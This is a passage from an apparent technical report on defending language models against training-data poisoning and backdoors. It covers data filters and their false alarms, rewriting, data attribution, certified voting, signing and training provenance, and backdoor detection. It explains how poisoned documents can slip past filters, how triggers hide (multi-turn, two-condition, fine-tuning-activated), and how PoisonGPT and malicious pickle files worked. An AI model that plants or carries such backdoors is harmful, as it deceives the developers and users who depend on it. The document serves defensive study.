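A developer can also train a classifier on examples labelled harmful or harmless, or prompt a language model to check whether each example looks suspicious. A language model is more flexible because the developer can describe a new threat in words without collecting thousands of labelled examples. But it is slower, and the text it processes could contain instructions meant to mislead it.

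Both methods work best when the harm is visible in the example, such as a request for help with a crime followed by a helpful answer. A document that looks normal and does harm only in combination with others is harder to judge. Banerjee and Aarne know of no method that detects backdoors a model infers by generalising from innocent-looking examples, or hidden traits that one model passes to another through unrelated text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found poisoned data that survived strong dataset-level defences. Their first title called such defences insufficient, but they replaced it with the more cautious claim that poisoning can survive them.

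### A filter that catches 99.9%

Banerjee and Aarne use simple arithmetic to show how accurate a filter for pretraining data would have to be. Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to reach the training run, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. If a filter removes a share *r* of the poison, the attacker has to plant 250/(1 − *r*) documents. If the filter removes 99.9%, the attacker has to plant 250,000, a thousand times as many as without a filter.

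At 1,150 tokens each, those documents contain about 287 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne compare this with a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, the amount needed to train a 5-trillion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. The poison would be 0.00029% of that corpus. If the filter removed 99% of the poison, the attacker would need a tenth as much.

The original study reports an average of 1,680 tokens per document, not 1,150. That raises the total to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus, which doesn't change the argument. Two other assumptions matter more. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough to poison a model almost 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested, and that each poisoned document has the same small chance of getting through. Real filters tend to miss particular kinds of text, so an attacker who finds one might get nearly everything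 past a filter that catches 99.9% of other poison.

The tiny percentage also makes the filter look less useful than it is. An attacker has to plant every poisoned document, whatever the size of the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 6,300 comments on random web pages would put 250 poisoned pages into a training set. A further filter that removed 99.9% of them would raise the number of comments needed to 6.3 million, which website owners would be more likely to notice. A worker at a data supplier who needed 50 poisoned examples to get through would have to submit 50,000, which is impossible in a delivery of 10,000. A filter this good would stop some attackers, provided they could not learn what it misses.

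### The cost of false alarms

Banerjee and Aarne's calculation assumes that the filter never flags a clean document. In practice, false alarms would greatly outnumber poisoned documents. The largest corpus in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents if each had 1,680 tokens. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean documents would flag about 155,000 of them, along with at most 250 poisoned ones.

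The table repeats this arithmetic for more accurate filters. It assumes that each one catches all 250 poisoned documents.

| Clean documents wrongly flagged | Number wrongly flagged | Poisoned share of everything flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 155,000 | 0.16% |
| 0.01% | 15,500 | 1.6% |
| 0.001% | 1,550 | 14% |
| 0.0001% | 155 | 62% |

If a filter flagged 0.1% of the corpus, a reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged document would need about 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and might still not recognise the poison. The developer could instead delete every flagged document unread. Losing 0.1% of the corpus would probably do little harm if the losses were random.

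The clean documents a filter removes by mistake probably wouldn't be random, because filters flag unusual text. Documents in minority languages or about computer security might disappear much more often than ordinary news. Halder and colleagues' theory of pretraining, in which rare examples carry much of the information, suggests that losing such documents could do disproportionate harm. The damage would also grow with the error rate. If *GradSentry*'s false-positive rates on fine-tuning data carried over to this corpus, which nobody has tested, it would discard between 93,000 and 16 million clean documents. Banerjee and Aarne report that many filters with good detection rates in small experiments become impractical at scale for this reason, and they expect even fairly good filters to make a model less capable.

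Computing time seems to be a smaller obstacle. Zhao and colleagues took 20 to 50 milliseconds to score each example with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a single processor could score 155 million examples in 36 to 90 days, and large developers have thousands of processors. Web documents would take longer to score because they are longer than most of the questions in the experiment.

### Measuring a filter with planted samples

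Developers can't measure how much poison a filter misses in real data, because they don't know where the poison is. They can estimate the amount with the same canary tests that reveal tampering, but the estimate requires many more planted samples.

A filter that misses 0.1% of poisoned samples at random would still catch all of 3,000 planted samples about 5% of the time, because 0.999^3000 is roughly 0.05. A developer whose filter catches all 3,000 can therefore be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. If the filter catches all of only 100 planted samples, the developer can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 3%.

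This confidence applies only to poison like the planted samples. If the developer copied them all from published attacks, the result is little evidence of how well the filter would catch a new method. One remedy is to have people who don't know how the filter works write new kinds of sample. They should also insert the samples at the start of the pipeline, as complete web pages or supplier files, because a test that begins halfway through can't reveal mistakes in the earlier steps.

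False alarms are easier to estimate. If nearly all the data is clean, the share of documents the filter flags is close to its false-alarm rate. This wouldn't work for a small fine-tuning dataset in which a tenth of the examples might be poisoned.

### Rewriting the text instead

Developers can use a language model to reword every example and then train on the new versions, which avoids having to decide which examples are poisoned. Ideally, the rewording destroys the trigger or the harmful response but keeps what is useful.

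Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested a version for fine-tuning called open-book benign rewriting. For each training example, their program searches a collection of harmless examples for the most similar ones. It then instructs a model to rewrite the training example to make it safe, using the harmless ones as a guide to wording. They tested the method on four models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba, against five kinds of backdoor that made the models answer harmful requests when a trigger was present.

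The table compares it with other defences. CROW changes the training method to make a model's layers behave more consistently, and CleanGen checks for suspicious words while the finished model writes. The success rates are averages over all the models and attacks, but the running times come from one attack on one model.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | None |
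| Rewriting with harmless examples as a guide | 30.7% | 38% |
| Rewriting with safety instructions only | 40.2% | 14% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 37% |
| CROW | 68.6% | 96% |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 619% |

Rewriting did better than the alternatives on average, but attacks still succeeded almost a third of the time. The results also depended on the model. With the guided method, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against one model and 44.6% against another.

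In a separate experiment, Halloran and Bhatt used poison without a trigger. They mixed harmful examples into a dataset of 5,000, at a rate of 2%, to weaken the models' safety training in general. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2.1% of harmful test requests before training on this dataset and 72.0% after. Guided rewriting reduced the figure to 33.4%. Plain paraphrasing did not help, with a figure of 73.3%.

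This fits Graf and colleagues' finding that rewriting removed most triggers from web text but left most of the planted claims. To remove harmful meaning, the rewriter has to recognise and change it, which again raises the problem of judging what is harmful.

Halloran and Bhatt also prove that, under their assumptions, a rewriter guided by harmless examples is more likely to produce harmless text than one without them. The theorem doesn't give the size of the increase or guarantee that any particular rewritten example will be safe.

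Rewriting an ordinary instruction dataset with the guided method did not make the models trained on it less capable. Their average scores across seven standard benchmarks were the same or slightly better. Rewriting pretraining data would take much more compute than these experiments did, since a language model would have to write out a new version of the whole corpus.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

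Data attribution starts from something a model does and looks for the training examples that caused it. The most direct way would be to retrain the model without each example in turn and see what changes, which is impossible with millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model. In the usual notation, the influence of a training example *x* on some output *f* is

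*I*(*x*) = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

Here ∇*L*(*x*) is the gradient of the training error on that example, and ∇*f* shows which changes to the weights would increase the output. The matrix *H* describes how the training error curves as the weights change. Roughly, an example has a high score if learning from it pushes the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely. For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have a billion rows and columns, so researchers use approximations, but even these take a lot of computing. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) describes this as a continuing obstacle for larger models and favours methods that compare gradients directly, which take less computing.

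Developers can use the scores to clean a dataset before retraining. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) applies them to toxic language in models with billions of parameters. It penalises the model during training for learning from examples that promote toxic answers, instead of deleting those examples, because filtering toxic text had generally worked less well than other methods.

Attribution scores can mislead because an example can score highly just by sharing some other feature with the model's answer. If an investigator tried to trace a flaw in login code, for instance, the top results might be harmless documents about login code. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check whether the top-scoring examples had the property in question. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that relying on one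 family of methods can give an incomplete picture. Someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supported their claim. An investigator who blames a supplier should therefore show that different methods identify the same examples, and ideally retrain a small model without them.

Backdoors pose a more basic difficulty. An investigator usually starts from a behaviour someone has noticed, so a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves nothing to trace. Banerjee and Aarne suggest starting from a list of behaviours that would be catastrophic, such as writing insecure code, and searching for examples that teach them. They think this may be easier than looking for every kind of poison, since the list could be fairly short. It would still produce false alarms. A search for examples that teach an agent to download and run a script would probably find thousands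 of ordinary installation guides.

### Guarantees by partition and voting

Another approach accepts that some poison will get through and limits its effect. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts and train one model on each. They assign each example to a part by its hash, so adding or removing an example affects only one part. The models vote on how to classify each new input, and the most common answer is used.

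Because each example influences only one model, *m* poisoned examples can change at most *m* votes. Each changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the result can't change as long as 2*m* is less than *a* − *b*.

Suppose 11 models classify a photograph of a road sign. Eight vote for "stop" and three for "speed limit". Two poisoned examples could at worst flip two of the eight votes, and "stop" would still win six to five. A third could reverse the result. The developer can therefore guarantee this answer against two added examples without knowing which they are or what trigger the attacker chose. Changing an existing example counts as two steps, a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers only one such change.

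The guarantee applies to one input at a time and means only that the poison didn't change the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because each model learned from a small part of the data. The guarantee no longer holds once the number of poisoned examples exceeds the limit.

Later work improved the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models, following a set plan, which gives a more precise estimate of the worst case. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second vote between the two leading answers. In tests on handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, this raised the share of images with a correct and guaranteed answer by up to 3 or 4 percentage points over the earlier methods, and by more when it started from a stronger version.

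Language models are much harder to protect this way because they need so much data. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the gap would have to exceed 500 votes, so a developer would need at least 501 models that all agreed. If the developer split the 260 billion tokens from Souly and colleagues' largest run among them, each model would get about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The developer would also have to run all 501 models to answer each question.

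The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that a cleverer method couldn't avoid this trade-off. If the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to learn a task, and the dataset contains *N* examples, then under the conjecture no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned ones. Partition and voting comes within a constant factor of that limit. For a model that reads digits, *n* is a small fraction of *N*, but a leading language model uses nearly all the text its developer can get, so its *N*/*n* may be close to one.

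Voting is also awkward with text. Classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, but hundreds of language models may word the same answer in hundreds of ways. The language models could vote on one token at a time, but each vote would then depend on the tokens already chosen.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) claims the first mathematical guarantees against poisoning for generated text, including instruction following, preference training and an agent's choice of tools. Guarantees are more realistic for these post-training tasks because a pretrained model can learn from few examples. A developer could split 100,000 fine-tuning examples among 501 copies of a model and still give each about 200. But every copy would start from the same pretrained weights, and if those contained a backdoor, all 501 could vote for the attacker's answer.

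## How can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A developer can easily prove that a model's files haven't changed since someone signed them. Proving which data and code produced those files is much harder, and the systems that attempt it mostly cover fine-tuning rather than the original training. This is a problem for anyone who builds on another company's model, because a backdoor in the original weights passes into every copy.

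The table lists the main methods, roughly from weakest to strongest proof. The last, a zero-knowledge proof, shows, without revealing the data, that someone did a computation correctly.

| Method | What a valid result shows | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes | These are the files that the signer approved | The signer, and the signer's control of the key | About one reading of each file |
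| Build record or bill of materials | The developer or its build service stated these ingredients and steps | The developer and its record-keeping | Mostly staff time |
| Secure hardware | This code ran on these inputs and produced these weights | The chip maker and whoever controls the machine | 3% to 10% more time in small tests |
| Replay | The repeated steps match the recorded data | Whoever repeats the steps | Repeating part or all of the training |
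| Zero-knowledge proof | Every step followed the stated rules on the stated data | The mathematics and the proof software | About 1,000 times the work of the training step |

### One changed record among 200,000

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reduce a dataset to one fingerprint. The paper's largest training set had 200,000 instruction-response pairs. For each pair, a program computes a hash from the instruction, the response and a note of the source, the licence and the software that prepared the text. It then combines the hashes two at a time, in a Merkle tree like Dahme's, until only one is left, which is the dataset's fingerprint.

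The developer signs this final hash and enters it in a transparency log, a public list in which nobody can change an old entry without others noticing. The log stops the developer from quietly replacing the hash later or giving different hashes to different customers.

If someone then alters one response, that record's hash changes, and so do the 18 combined hashes above it, including the final one. A verifier who recomputes the tree finds that the final hash doesn't match the signed one. With only the final hash, the verifier can tell that something changed but not which record. If the developer kept the whole tree, the verifier can follow the mismatch down from the top and reach the altered record in 18 steps, while the other 199,999 records still match. The verifier still can't tell what the record used to contain, or whether someone poisoned it or corrected a spelling mistake.

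This check doesn't connect the dataset to any model. A developer could publish the fingerprint of a vetted dataset and train on a different one.

### Signing the finished model

Model signing applies the same method to the finished weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the written standard that followed in June.

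Under the standard, the signer makes a manifest, a list of the model's files with a hash for each, and signs the whole list, so an attacker can't leave the weights alone and swap a smaller file, such as the settings. The list can also include information such as the version or the training configuration. The signature goes into a separate file, so the signer doesn't have to repackage the model. OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025) adds that users can verify just the files they need, which helps when a hub offers a model in several formats.

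The verifier also has to know whose key made the signature. The standard accepts company certificates, plain keys, and self-signed certificates, which anyone can make in any name. It also accepts signatures made through Sigstore, a free public service that gives the signer a temporary key and records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users check a model by naming the identity they expect and the login service that confirms it. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend Sigstore for open models because developers have no long-term key to guard. An attacker who took over the developer's login could still sign a corrupted model, but the developer might notice the signature in the public log.

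The chip company NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue, NGC. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, a customer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a free tool to check them. Verification fails if anyone has altered a file since NVIDIA signed the model.

The signer may not be the organisation that trained the model. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but a customer would also need evidence from Meta to check whether they match Meta's original weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly distinguish the trainer from the publisher, and note that a trainer that doesn't fully trust the publisher may want to sign a model before handing it over.

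### An authentic model and a clean one

A signature can establish only that a model is authentic, meaning it comes unchanged from the publisher named on it. An authentic model is not necessarily clean, because it may have hidden behaviour that an attacker planted.

Mithril Security demonstrated the first problem in 2023 with PoisonGPT, a version of the open language model GPT-J-6B that its staff had edited to spread misinformation. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under an address that looked legitimate. Millet writes in *AICert v1.0* that standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. If the original developer had signed its releases, a user who checked for that signature would have rejected the fake.

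If the original developer had itself trained GPT-J-6B on poisoned data, the signature would have been valid and the same user would have accepted the model.

### How many models carry a signature

No one seems to have published the share of models that developers sign in 2026. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three registries for other software, but it predates the OpenSSF standard.

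NVIDIA has made the clearest commitment to signing. It has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major model hub to offer signing. OpenSSF also names Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, where it built a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Automatic signing removes the work that seems to have put developers off Hugging Face's older signing method. But it would also give a valid signature to a file that an attacker had altered on the developer's computer before the upload.

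These efforts cover a small part of the models people can download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face alone. Signing also protects only people who verify the signature, which takes four steps with NVIDIA's tool. NVIDIA doesn't report how many customers complete them.

### Build records and bills of materials

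Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for recording how developers produce software. Google based it on its internal rules and later gave it to OpenSSF. The service that builds a program writes and signs a provenance document, which lists the source code, the other software the program depends on, and the tools and process used to build the program. Each SLSA level sets stricter conditions than the one below.

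Chaudhuri and colleagues consider a provenance document useful for security only if a trusted service creates it during the build, in an isolated environment. Otherwise, the person who tampered with the build could also write the document. For a model, the training run counts as the build. Its inputs are the datasets, the training software and any pretrained model, which should have its own provenance document.

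In April 2024, Google's internal catalogue recorded each model's name, unique version number, format, location, size and owner. It also recorded the dates of creation and last change, the documentation, the data structure and a hash. Entries for datasets described the kind of data they contained. Such records also help engineers trace the effects of accidental errors. If they find that one version of a training library did some arithmetic wrongly, they can look up every model trained with it.

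A bill of materials lists what a product contains. Software companies already write them, and several groups want an equivalent for AI. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) proposes one that covers the training data, the code and procedure, the computing power used, the costs and compliance with the law, all tied to a hash of the weights. Other versions add the software the model depends on and its intended uses. The US Army asked companies for information about such documents in November 2023.

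A sceptical customer might try to check the document by training a second model from the listed ingredients and comparing its hash with the original's. The hashes would almost never match, even if the document were true. Aguirre and Millet point out that identical code and data can give different weights on each run. One cause is that processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and small differences grow over many steps.

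Comparing the two models' behaviour instead wouldn't show that the developer had listed all its data, because a poisoned model scores about the same as a clean one on ordinary tests. Retraining would also cost about as much as the original run. A bill of materials is therefore a statement by the developer that a customer can't check independently, though the customer can hold the developer to it later.

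### Chips that sign what they ran

Secure hardware can record training as it happens, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's account. Aguirre and Millet describe AICert, a prototype that Mithril Security built with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers.

As the machine starts, the module stores hashes of the firmware, important system files and the program that loads the operating system. It then adds hashes of the training settings and data. When training ends, it adds a hash of the finished weights and signs the set with a key that outsiders can't copy. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If someone started the machine with altered software or added a file to the training data, at least one hash would differ.

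AICert uses a virtual module, which a cloud company provides as software. The prototype runs only on Microsoft's cloud, so a verifier has to trust Microsoft too. The prototype handles fine-tuning on public data but not training from scratch, and no outside group had audited it when Aguirre and Millet wrote about it. They give no figure for how much it slows training.

Matching hashes in AICert show that the developer used the stated data, but that data may be poisoned. They therefore don't support the claim, made in an article on AICert, that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors". The same article acknowledges that the project had yet to address poisoned models and datasets.

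*Atlas*, a design from the chip maker Intel (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), extends the record across the whole pipeline. Each stage runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. When the stage ends, the system signs a record of every input, every output and the software that ran. Each record also contains a hash of the previous stage's record. If somebody skips a stage, changes the order or alters a dataset between two stages, the records no longer match.

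A public log stores these records and the approved hash of each component. When a new stage receives a dataset or model, the verification service checks who signed it and whether it matches the approved hash. It then confirms that the earlier stages ran on the expected systems and traces the chain back as far as the verifier requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two kinds of small language model, BERT and a program that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to the training time, and storing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. They also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning models such as Llama 2 in secure environments added less than 10% overhead. Akgül and colleagues measured 3% to 6% overhead, but they ran only their control software in the secure environment and most of the calculation outside it.

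None of these figures comes from pretraining a large model, and Spoczynski and colleagues call their tests preliminary. Atlas protects the main processor and the data it sends to the graphics processors (GPUs), but at the time it could not fully attest what happened on the GPUs, which do most of the computation in large-model training. A run spread over thousands of GPUs would also need a record from every machine.

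Atlas assumes that the chips and cryptography have no known flaws, and it excludes physical attacks on the hardware. Those assumptions are reasonable when a developer rents machines and worries about the cloud company's staff. They are weaker when a customer distrusts the developer, because a large developer may own the data center and could spend months trying to extract a signing key from its machines.

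### Repeating part of the training

Replay lets a verifier check training without special chips. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints and publishes hashes that commit it to those checkpoints and to the order of the data. The verifier then picks some stretches of the run, repeats the training for each one from the preceding checkpoint using the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

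Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches of equal length, and the verifier repeats ten of them, chosen at random after the run. If the developer secretly added 250 poisoned documents at random points, the chance that none of them falls in the ten stretches is about 0.99^250, or 8%. But Souly and colleagues taught one model a backdoor with four entirely poisoned batches. If all four fell in the same stretch, the verifier would have a 1% chance of choosing it.

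Even a verifier who chooses the right stretch of training may miss an extra document. An honest repetition won't match the saved weights exactly, so the verifier has to allow small differences, and one extra document in a large batch might change the weights by less than that. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, therefore class replay as a method that needs few resources but gives only statistical evidence. Akgül and colleagues add that a developer may be able to choose favourable checkpoints or manipulate the logs, which is why the developer should publish the hashes before the verifier chooses a stretch.

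A stricter version has several companies run the same training. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree and repeats only that step. According to Xia and colleagues, this works as long as one of the companies is honest, and researchers have found ways to remove the random differences between machines. But the method requires at least one extra training run. In both versions, whoever repeats the training needs the data and the weights, which a commercial developer will rarely share.

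### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep the data and weights secret. The verifier also doesn't need to trust a chip maker and can check the finished proof in seconds or less.

The developer first commits to the starting model, the dataset and the training rules by publishing their hashes. It then expresses each operation of the training as equations over whole numbers, and proves that it knows values that satisfy them all. In simplified form, the claim for a run of *T* steps is that

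θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ∇*L*(θₜ; *B*ₜ), with every example in *B*ₜ drawn from *D*, for *t* = 0, 1, …, *T* − 1

Here θₜ stands for the weights at step *t*, *B*ₜ for the batch of examples, *D* for the committed dataset, ηₜ for the learning rate and ∇*L* for the gradient. The starting and final weights must match the published hashes.

Checking every equation would take the verifier as long as the training, but asking random questions is much faster. Most of a neural network's computation consists of adding up long lists of products. A technique called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^*n* terms to *n* short rounds, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer has to give a consistent answer. If the original claim was false, it is almost impossible for the developer to stay consistent through every round.

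Akgül and colleagues built such a system for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additional tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, LoRA at rank 8 (the rank sets the size of the added tables) trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so there is much less to prove. When the researchers changed the learning rate partway through a run, the proof failed.

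Proving one step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. At rank 8, one machine would need 47 hours to prove 10,000 steps, though several machines can share the work. Merging the 10,000 proofs took under nine minutes. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 0.18 seconds. The proof system's rounded arithmetic made the fine-tuned models slightly worse, with perplexity 2% to 3% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

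These times are hard to apply to other models because Akgül and colleagues don't name the model they fine-tuned or give its size. Xia and colleagues compare the system with VeriLoRA, a newer system whose developers report model sizes. The table adds two more systems described in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so only the large differences mean much.

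| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Each LoRA step | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| VeriLoRA | Each LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | Each full training step | VGG-11, an older image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds per test |
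| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per test |

VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long to prove a training step as to run it, so proving one day of training would take almost three years on the same equipment. Proving also requires a lot of memory because the proof must cover every intermediate result. For a single LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters, that comes to about 2.9 terabytes, and the step fits on one GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. Pretraining changes all the weights and runs far longer, and Liang and colleagues judge that proving every such update for a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

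One system avoids the work of proving how a model was trained by proving how well the finished model predicts text. The developer first commits to the weights, and an auditor then chooses the text, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The published times cover the model's main operations but not a complete proof.

Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it contains no evidence about the training data or process. For a customer worried about backdoors, it is a secure version of the accuracy test that Gu and colleagues' poisoned digit reader passed. A backdoored model will get a genuine high score unless the auditor happens to include the trigger in the test data.

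Proofs of each training step can protect better against poisoning. A method by Akgül and colleagues lets a developer prove that no category of data exceeded a stated limit, for example that medical examples made up at most 5% of each pass through the data. This would detect the attack that the Coalition for Secure AI warned about, in which an insider raises the share of forum text without changing any document. It works only if the category labels are right, since the proof system doesn't verify whether a document marked as news came from a forum.

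A verifier who never sees the training data can't search it for poison and must rely on whatever checks the developer made before committing to it.

### A true record of poisoned data

A poisoned model can pass every check described here. A developer that misses poisoned web pages in its training data can still sign the dataset, train in secure hardware and produce a zero-knowledge proof for every step. The checks are right to pass, because the developer did exactly what it claimed. Stronger cryptography wouldn't help, because the developer made no false claim for it to detect.

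The records rule out some poisoning attacks. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an insider who secretly trains a corrupted version and swaps it for the real model. That insider would also need a valid signature and, if the training is attested or proven, a false training record. An attacker who can't forge these has to put the poison in the declared data, where filters and reviewers may find it and where it remains as evidence.

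Records also make a recall possible. Laufer and colleagues found long family trees of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face descended from shared originals. They traced these families through developers' published model descriptions, which may be missing or wrong. If each model carried a signed record with its parent's hash, as in Atlas, a hub that learned of a backdoor in one model could find every recorded descendant and warn their users. Investigators could also trace several corrupted models back to a shared dataset.

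A recall can begin only after somebody discovers the backdoor. If nobody comes across the trigger or finds the behaviour by examining the model, customers might use a poisoned model for years even though the developer keeps perfect records.

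## Can examiners find a backdoor in a finished model?

Examiners who have a model's weights can find many simple backdoors, but no known examination can show that a model has none. Most published detection rates come from models that researchers poisoned themselves, usually so that a fixed trigger produced a fixed response. Detection is less reliable when the response varies or appears only sometimes. For some kinds of neural network, researchers have also proved mathematically that a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that no test of the weights would reliably reveal.

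An examiner can scan the model's files for malicious code, test its answers, or study its weights and internal activity. A model can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

### Malicious code in the model file

Many developers store models as pickle files, a format from the Python programming language. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object in the computer's memory, and those instructions can call other functions. An attacker can add instructions that run when someone loads the model. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that major machine-learning frameworks still rely on the format and that people who download models from public hubs have little protection. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and their descriptions, so loading them doesn't run code.

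A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. In *Detecting AI Pickling*, a study for the SANS security institute, Nice (2026) tested whether such scanners could screen models that a company copies from public hubs into its own registry. Nice prepared clean and altered files in three storage formats and ran four scanners on them. The scanners could detect the added code, but their results differed. Some flagged harmless models, and others missed malicious files in a particular format. Nice concludes that a company shouldn't base a pass or fail decision on a single tool.

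*SafePickle* (2026) reports larger gaps. It compares a detector that learns from examples with four existing scanners on 727 labelled files from Hugging Face. The existing scanners had F1 scores between 7% and 63%, and the new detector scored 90%. The F1 score combines the share of malicious files a tool finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On files another team collected, the new detector scored 81% and that team's own method scored 76%. Part of the new detector's lead in the first test therefore probably came from testing on data similar to its training data.

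A company can reduce the problem by combining several scanners, or largely avoid it by accepting only formats that can't hold code.

### What 10,000 clean answers can show

In a black-box test, the examiner sees only the model's inputs and outputs. If the examiner tries 10,000 prompts and finds no failure, they can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind. The arithmetic is the same as for samples planted to test a filter.

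That limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and a secret trigger will almost never appear in those. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 200,000³ possible three-token strings, or 8 quadrillion. The 10,000 test prompts could cover about a trillionth of them. Trying every string at a million prompts a second would take roughly 250 years, and a fourth token would multiply the time by 200,000.

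The trading firm Jane Street set this problem as a public puzzle, using three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by an entrant called zxsimon, describes an unsuccessful attempt that used an automated assistant to send the models a wide variety of prompts.

Some backdoors are easier to find than the arithmetic suggests, because the model also responds to approximations of the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft gave backdoored models random selections of the trigger's tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An examiner who tried every token in the vocabulary one by one would probably have found that backdoor. Other models were less sensitive to partial triggers, and the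 researchers saw no clear pattern by size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers.

Other triggers can't be found by trying short strings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose trigger is spread over several turns of a conversation, and one that activates when a customer fine-tunes the model, which an examiner who tests the model as delivered would never set off. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as an American codebase and the name of a particular company. The developer's tests might contain plenty of American code without including that name.

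Black-box tests are still useful for finding faults that appear on ordinary prompts, but they can't support a claim that a model has no backdoor. Capability scores can't either, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did about as well on standard benchmarks as clean ones.

### Seven years of TrojAI

White-box tests use the weights and internal activity, which may contain traces of a backdoor even when the trigger is absent. The largest public effort to find such traces was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA announced it in 2019, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, give its results. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.)

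The programme ran as a series of contests. Evaluators, including a team at NIST, trained clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted detection programs, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen. Early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones added text classifiers, reinforcement learning agents and finally language models.

Most teams settled on one of two approaches. One, weight analysis, compares statistics of a model's weights with those of known clean and backdoored models. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model. It worked best on small models when the teams had plenty of examples for comparison, but in large networks the trace of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

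Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the program takes each possible label and searches for a small change that makes the model give that label to many different pictures. If a change works almost every time, the model may have a backdoor. Trigger inversion took far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew.

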